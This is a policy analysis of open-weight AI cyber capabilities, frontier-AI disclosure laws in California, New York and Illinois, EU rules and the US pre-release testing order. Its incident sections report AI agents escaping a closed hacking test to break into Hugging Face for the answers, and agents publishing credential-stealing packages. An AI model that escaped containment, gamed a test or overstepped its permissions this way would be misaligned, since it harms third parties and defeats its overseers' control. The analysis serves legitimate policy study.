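Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after a model's weights are published. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, its July predecessor, with much more training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the practice exercises, but kept general programming. It said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

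For comparison, Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
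| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The safeguard doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 percent unfiltered to 19 percent as released, but this effect is small beside the general improvement. The released model scored 47.7 points higher than K3, and without the cuts it would have scored 57.2 points higher, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the gain. If the score had climbed steadily between mid-July and late October, that sixth would equal a little over two weeks of progress.

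One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Repairing a large program requires a lot of knowledge about how programs break. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the cuts may not have removed what K3 had already learned. The safeguard isn't permanent either, because people can train an open-weight model on the missing material. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists adding harmful abilities among the things developers can't prevent after release.

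Moonshot's test may understate the effect of removing data. When a model solves nine tasks in ten, a test has little room to show differences. The tasks that only the unfiltered version solved could also be the most dangerous. Removing data might work better in biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is more specialized than programming.

Government tests confirm how quickly the models improved. In July, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found that K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic gives only to vetted organizations.

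AISI used three new cyber ranges with some basic defenses that its earlier ranges lacked, such as real-time antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one of these ranges, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Neither model completed the hardest range.

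K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to alter or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Even with the cuts, it is better at hacking than any model the public could download before, though Moonshot can still say that it did not extend the absolute frontier, because Anthropic has stronger hosted models.

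### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first hosted model that matched a given open-weight model's performance and counting the time between the two releases. The result depends on which ability they test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index of general ability. AISI tests hacking, and so does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

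| Published in 2026 | Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| October | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 3 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| December 3 | Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| December 8 | AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

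The last figure is the time from the launch of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI says only that the gap has "broadly held" since July, when it estimated 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best current estimate is therefore about five months for hacking and two to three months for general ability. Moonshot's cuts may explain part of the difference between these two estimates, but the tests are too different to be sure.

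The lag is smallest at release and grows until the next strong open-weight model arrives. By December 3, 29 days after its release, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, is about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

For cyberattacks, the lag between hosted and open-weight models is the time defenders have to prepare. When a hosted model gains a new ability, security teams with vetted access can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers have the same ability without filters or monitoring, and many more people can exploit any flaws that remain.

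Five months is a short time for that work. Nearly seven months into Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws reported to them, although many of the reports were recent. Developers could give defenders more time to prepare by giving them access to unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have a model that reaches a given score well before they sell one that does.

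These estimates are weak evidence about biology, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities. In biology, the lag may sometimes be almost zero. Zhang reports that in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory troubleshooting and found it only 1.2 percentage points behind one of its frontier hosted models. Even a five-month lag would be too short to develop, make and distribute a new vaccine.

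### The case for openness and the case against

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes how chief executives took up the argument over open weights in July 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools, and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that making AI widely available helps prevent a few companies and governments from controlling it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied to neither directly. He did not ask for a general ban on open weights, but called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

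All three have commercial interests here. Nvidia makes the chips that people run open models on, and Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with free ones. But their arguments can be judged separately from those interests.

Moonshot makes a strong case that open models help defenders by letting more organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Those organizations often lack the staff or paperwork to qualify for vetted access. But Glasswing's bottleneck was checking and repairing flaws, so another tool for finding them adds to the backlog. Zhang also notes that attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

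Zuckerberg's concern about concentrated control is harder to answer, because without open weights a handful of companies decide who may use the best models, subject to government instructions. Publishing weights reduces that power but does not remove it, because very few companies can afford to train a model like K3.1 Pro, and they can stop publishing whenever they like. Özcan and colleagues add that many "open" developers withhold the training data and code, so nobody else could rebuild the model.

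People mainly disagree about how much harm follows once a model's abilities have spread and can't be recalled. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been public for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed, which some people called "Black October".

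On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He still expects an acceleration of existing problems rather than a collapse, and points out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. That is a reasonable reading of October, but the quiet month he first relied on is weak evidence. The NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September and reported that attackers were using cheap open models, so some of the harm had probably begun before anyone published figures on it.

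### Whether foreign models make American rules futile

If a Chinese company will publish a comparable model anyway, strict American rules may seem only to slow American developers. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, comes close to this position when it discusses a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It agrees with the alliance that nobody can now limit AI's hacking abilities to well-intentioned users.

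That is a good argument against a rule meant to prevent an ability from ever becoming available, because such a rule fails as soon as one capable developer anywhere publishes its weights. But a rule can also aim to delay an ability, and then the lag matters more than whether foreign models exist.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model with a new hacking ability, and a Chinese open-weight model will match it 150 days later. If officials delay the American model's release for 30 days while vetted defenders use it, the defenders get a month in which criminals can't try to get past its filters. If officials delay it for a year, the last 215 days achieve very little, because attackers already have the Chinese model. The lag therefore limits how long a delay is useful. A 30-day review is well within that limit, but an open-ended licensing process could easily exceed it.

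The delay might also postpone the Chinese model, because developers can't distill a hosted model until they can access it. Amodei's proposed controls on chips and distillation are also meant to hold back imitators. These controls may be hard to enforce, since the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin.

For American open-weight models, the argument depends on how strong the model is. Blocking Amazon's Ergo on December 1 would have protected almost nobody from hacking if K3.1 Pro, which was already available, was stronger, as the general index suggests. But if an American company published weights as capable as its best hosted model, it would eliminate the lag between hosted and downloadable models. Foreign competition is no reason to allow that, because no foreign developer has yet published a model that capable.

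### China's draft export controls

The futility argument also depends on China continuing to let its companies publish their models. On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defense industries and core government systems.

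The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

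The exemption presumably covers K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. It is unclear whether the controls would cover its successors, because officials might not treat a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking as one of the listed technologies. If they did, Moonshot would need a license before publishing new weights, and China would have a form of prior approval for open release that American companies oppose at home. If they didn't, or if they granted every simplified license, the controls would hardly affect the open-weight models that attackers use. American lawmakers should not rely on the draft or assume that the supply of strong Chinese open-weight models will continue unchanged.

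### Deciding what is safe to publish

Nobody can correct a mistaken release, so most policy research on open weights is about the decision to publish. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model further only after showing that the risks are manageable. They note that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

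*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the AI company Thinking Machines applied a similar idea to its model Inkling. At each stage the company chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, and a model it holds back now may become safe to publish later. Because Inkling was not a frontier model, the main question was whether releasing its weights would add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

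Comparing a model with those already available is sensible, but the standard weakens whenever a careless developer releases a more dangerous model, because every later developer can cite that model for comparison. K3.1 Pro passes Moonshot's own test because DeepSeek's model scored higher. Thinking Machines accepts that a finding of no added danger is not enough by itself.

Zhang identifies another problem, which is that safety tests often don't specify who the attacker is. A model may be harmless in the hands of a novice with a week to spare and dangerous in those of a trained team with money and a year. Zhang proposes that developers state six things before testing:

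- the attacker's technical skill
- knowledge of the field
- organization
- equipment
- money
- time

A developer that guesses wrong about these can tighten access to a hosted model, but not to a model whose weights it has published. It should therefore assume a more capable attacker when it publishes weights than when it hosts the model.

Zhang writes that British and American government bodies have recognized restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for doing it. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could receive an alarming result from even a well-designed CAISI test and publish the weights the next day. A veto on release would matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer of a hosted model could still respond to the warning after release. Yet Microsoft's plan would exempt open-weight models.

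A less drastic rule would require developers to offer a model in hosted form for a fixed period before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited 12 days, and AISI's results came out 34 days after the weights were published, too late to affect the decision to release them. Faster testing is possible, since AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of K3 in July, before its weights were due. American law couldn't impose a waiting period on Moonshot, but it could on Amazon and other American developers, whose customers could use the hosted version in the meantime.

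## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed close copies. All three laws require developers to disclose how they manage the worst risks, but none lets officials stop a developer from releasing a model. California Assembly staff called the state's bill "light-touch" in July 2025, while legislators were still amending it.

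### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law applies to frontier developers, which train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties, and all its fines, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An Assembly committee had proposed a $100 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents.

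The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
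- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Information that people can easily get elsewhere doesn't count, which makes this partly a test of uplift.

SB 53's definition covers a person who uses a model for advice on biological weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out more or less alone. The spies who used Claude in 2025 chose the targets and approved the attacks, so their campaign would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it had caused. A developer could comply with the law while publishing little about ordinary criminal hackers, although the large companies' frameworks do cover them.

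A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. For each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security. Normally every three months, it must send the state's emergency office, Cal OES, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

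California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

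Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, according to the law firm O'Melveny. An employee working on an unrelated product who reports the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

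Only the state's attorney general can enforce the developers' duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The original draft set a maximum of $10 million for the worst events, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Even for the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Repeated violations would cost more, but a large developer probably has more to fear from bad publicity and lawsuits that cite the violation.

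### A company's own plan as the legal standard

SB 53 lets each company decide in its framework how safe its models must be, then requires the company to follow that framework and not mislead the public about it. American consumer protection law treats privacy policies in much the same way. A company may publish a weak policy, but the government can accuse it of deception if it breaks that policy.

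California nearly took another approach in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have held developers to an outside standard, barring them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have required a yearly independent audit and a means of shutting the model down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his veto message that it regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they would be used in risky settings.

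SB 53 dropped the outside standard, the audit and the shutdown requirement. Before it passed, legislators weakened it further by removing audits that would have begun in 2030 and the attorney general's power to write rules, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. They also narrowed the duty to report hacking incidents to those that cause physical harm, which became important within a year.

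The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows the right standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while regulating too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. It relies on companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives officials some means of checking their claims.

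But company lawyers will tend to prefer vague wording under this approach, because outsiders can almost never show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only a version much closer to California's SB 53. The main differences from SB 53 are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, higher fines for repeat violations, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

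Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, which no other state does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also adds duties on internal whistleblower reports and reserves AI regulation for the state, so cities can't write their own rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

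| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois fines come from the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

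Two other law firms disagree about whether the three laws form the patchwork that industry complains about. Levi and colleagues, of Skadden, say the Illinois law adds to an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The second view seems closer to the truth, since a company that meets the 72-hour deadline and pays for the Illinois audit will have done most of what California requires.

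However, all three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, so an event that falls outside one state's definition also falls outside the others'. Reports to all three states are therefore unlikely to reveal much more than reports to one.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required additional safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or acting against instructions, not to protect against human hackers.

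OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). It considered the extra safeguards necessary only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the new model's safety report. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

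The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. This is a strong point because OpenAI wrote the framework, decided whether the model met its conditions, and then settled what the unclear passage meant. If a developer can do all this at the time of a release, the framework restrains it very little. OpenAI may still have always intended this reading, and a court would have to weigh the original text against the company's explanation. Legislators could discourage such disputes by requiring courts to read unclear wording against the developer, as they often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it.

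The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It appears to have announced no action on the complaint since.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and stick to it. Disclosure had some value in this case, since Johnston's group could compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised in its framework. But OpenAI had published that framework in April 2025, before SB 53 existed. The law added the possibility of a fine, which no one has yet tested.

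### The European Union's stricter version

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of the most advanced models. Under Article 55, they must test these models, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce "systemic" risks; protect the models from theft; and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

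Developers can show that they comply with EU law by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI has done. The code lets each company write its own framework and decide how much risk is acceptable, but the European Commission can find the result inadequate and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU does not require approval before release, but the Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal goes well beyond disclosure.

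The code also requires much more information about incidents than SB 53 does. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and explain the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. SB 53 requires only the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, whether it involved internal use, and a short description, and it makes follow-up reports optional.

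### Incidents that fell outside the definitions

The events that have tested these reporting duties so far involved models acting on their own. These events are still relevant to misuse, because the same definitions determine what a company must report when a person uses its model to cause harm.

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

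Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the definition that the three states share. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with model weights, if someone dies or is injured
- loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
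- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the last category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all its conditions. A developer would often have to investigate an event thoroughly to tell whether it demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, yet a report is meant to start that investigation. Jonathan Snow, a California official at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

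OpenAI did report the breach in Europe, but it may not have been required to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI, explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and never adapted it to the underlying models. The definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so breaking into a company's computers may not qualify.

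The Commission tried to solve this problem with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice counts them too, but neither text binds a court. The law also may not cover unreleased models, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption doesn't extend to real-world testing, but that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which strengthened the case for reporting. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the break-in.

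In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software components, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found that OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office. An Australian government health portal was breached in June, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that incident. LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason. A company that reads the text narrowly can leave such events unreported without clearly breaking the law, and regulators can't challenge that reading if they don't know about the event.

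Even when a company reports an incident, it may do so late. OpenAI agents spent two months in the spring posting about 18,000 messages on a disused German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI reported the incident but would not say when. The law requires a report "without undue delay", so the date would show whether OpenAI complied.

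The same gap affects biological misuse. California Governor Newsom's September 2026 order on AI, *Executive Order N-9-26*, refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. If a developer blocks such an attempt and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not appear to require the developer to report it to the state. Yet regulators could learn from a failed attempt which safeguard worked and how close the person came to succeeding.

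### What disclosure has produced so far

These laws mainly produce published frameworks and model reports that outsiders can criticize. Much of this material would probably exist anyway, since the leading developers were publishing frameworks before any state required them. The laws make it harder for those developers to stop, and they extend the duty to competitors that might prefer to disclose less.

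Incident reporting has made much less information public. GovAI's September 2026 brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, and voluntary statements by AI companies and their victims. Cal OES may have learned of other incidents through confidential reports, but outsiders can't know this until the first yearly summary. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states had to ask OpenAI for information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the breach, but they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

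LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. LawAI proposes requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years and letting Cal OES compel records and testimony. It would also base the duty on events a developer can observe, such as a theft of weights or a cyberattack by a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Both LawAI and GovAI want developers to report near misses.

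A broader duty could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. That is a good reason to leave out routine misuse, such as the many hacking requests that filters block every day, and to require individual reports only for successful attacks and serious attempts to make weapons. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports. A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to disclose. LawAI's proposal partly addresses this by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

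Even with better reporting, a disclosure law can't stop a developer that honestly describes an unacceptable risk from releasing the model. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also exclude some dangerous models. LawAI notes that it is unclear whether the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach exceeded it.

### California's move beyond disclosure

California is already reconsidering its approach. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up certification for independent organizations that assess models and create a state registry of AI auditors. His executive order of September 18 also asked officials to study a wider definition of incidents, independent checks on company frameworks, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the kill switch revives part of the bill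 Newsom vetoed in 2024.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the resulting proposals. They would replace SB 53's central mechanism, which leaves safety standards to each company, with baseline standards set by the state. Independent organizations would test models during training and after release. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but this would work only for hosted models. The proposals are much stricter than OpenAI's blueprint, although they would not require officials to approve every release.

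California's experience offers some support for starting with light rules and tightening them later. The state proposed stricter rules less than a year after SB 53 took effect, which is fast for a legislature. But the incidents that prompted the change became public largely without the law's help, and the proposals are not yet law. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that on December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week to prepare agencies for bills drafted by four legislators. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. He could call a special session so that the bills take effect immediately, unless Congress overrides state rules on frontier models first.

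## The US scheme for voluntary testing before release

The federal government has no law like SB 53. It relies on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order lets developers volunteer their strongest models for an official test before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used a separate legal power against Anthropic, which had to take two models off the market. By the end of June, OpenAI was also holding back a model at the government's request, though neither company had broken any rule in the order.

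### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, that draft would have let officials examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30 days.

The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access to it, and work with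 officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which press reports usually describe simply as up to 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so a developer could comply and still keep the public waiting for months.

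Much of the order concerns defense. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real and distribute patches. This is a sensible priority because checking and repairing flaws slowed Project Glasswing. The order creates no new crimes, but it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

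The testing section's final clause provides that the section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only that section, although a White House official later described it as a bar on mandatory licensing. Another provision preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the power to control exports.

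### A cyber test with no biological counterpart

The NSA's designation depends only on cyber ability. A model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The strongest general models tend to be good at both biology and hacking, so officials would probably see most of the relevant ones, but the classified test would not measure biological ability. The priority for prosecutors also covers only computer crime.

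Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that this gap is dangerous because a 30-day look at a finished model would not leave enough time to build defenses against a biological attack. They propose starting work on stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for detecting outbreaks and DNA screening before a dangerous model exists.

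They also worry that companies may withhold bad news from the government. The order does not require a developer to report alarming biological abilities it discovers in its next model, and its executives have seen how abruptly officials can react to such news. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Kristoffersen (2026) makes a related complaint about the debate in Congress, where the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard choices.

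### What CAISI tests, and with what money

CAISI examines models under separate agreements that predate the order. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, modeled on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. The new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so CAISI can test what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. Staff can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

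The agreements cover national security in general, so they allow biological tests that the order's designation does not require. But a developer can stop cooperating at any time, and CAISI has very little money. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts its operating budget at $15 million and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to do its work under Trump's own AI plan. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives an allocation of $10 million and says this is about one-eighth of what the British equivalent gets, which would make British funding roughly equal to the $84 million estimate. Both figures for CAISI are less than a fifth of that estimate.

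The AP calls CAISI "tiny" without giving a headcount. Its leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would run it temporarily. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would help with funding, but recruiting may be harder. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with doctorates in AI go into government.

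### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reported this to the Treasury Secretary. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it shut the models off for everyone.

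The letter named both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day as the letter, also lists both and adds that its other models were unaffected. Lutnick named the same two when he withdrew the controls, in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. But Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) mentions only Fable 5, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins write of a ban on Mythos. The confusion is understandable, because Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5 and the government let Mythos 5 return first.

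The Commerce Department did not publish the letter or explain its reasons. According to the legal website Just Security, the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that a particular export needs a license. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to the mere use of an AI model was new, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law allows it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

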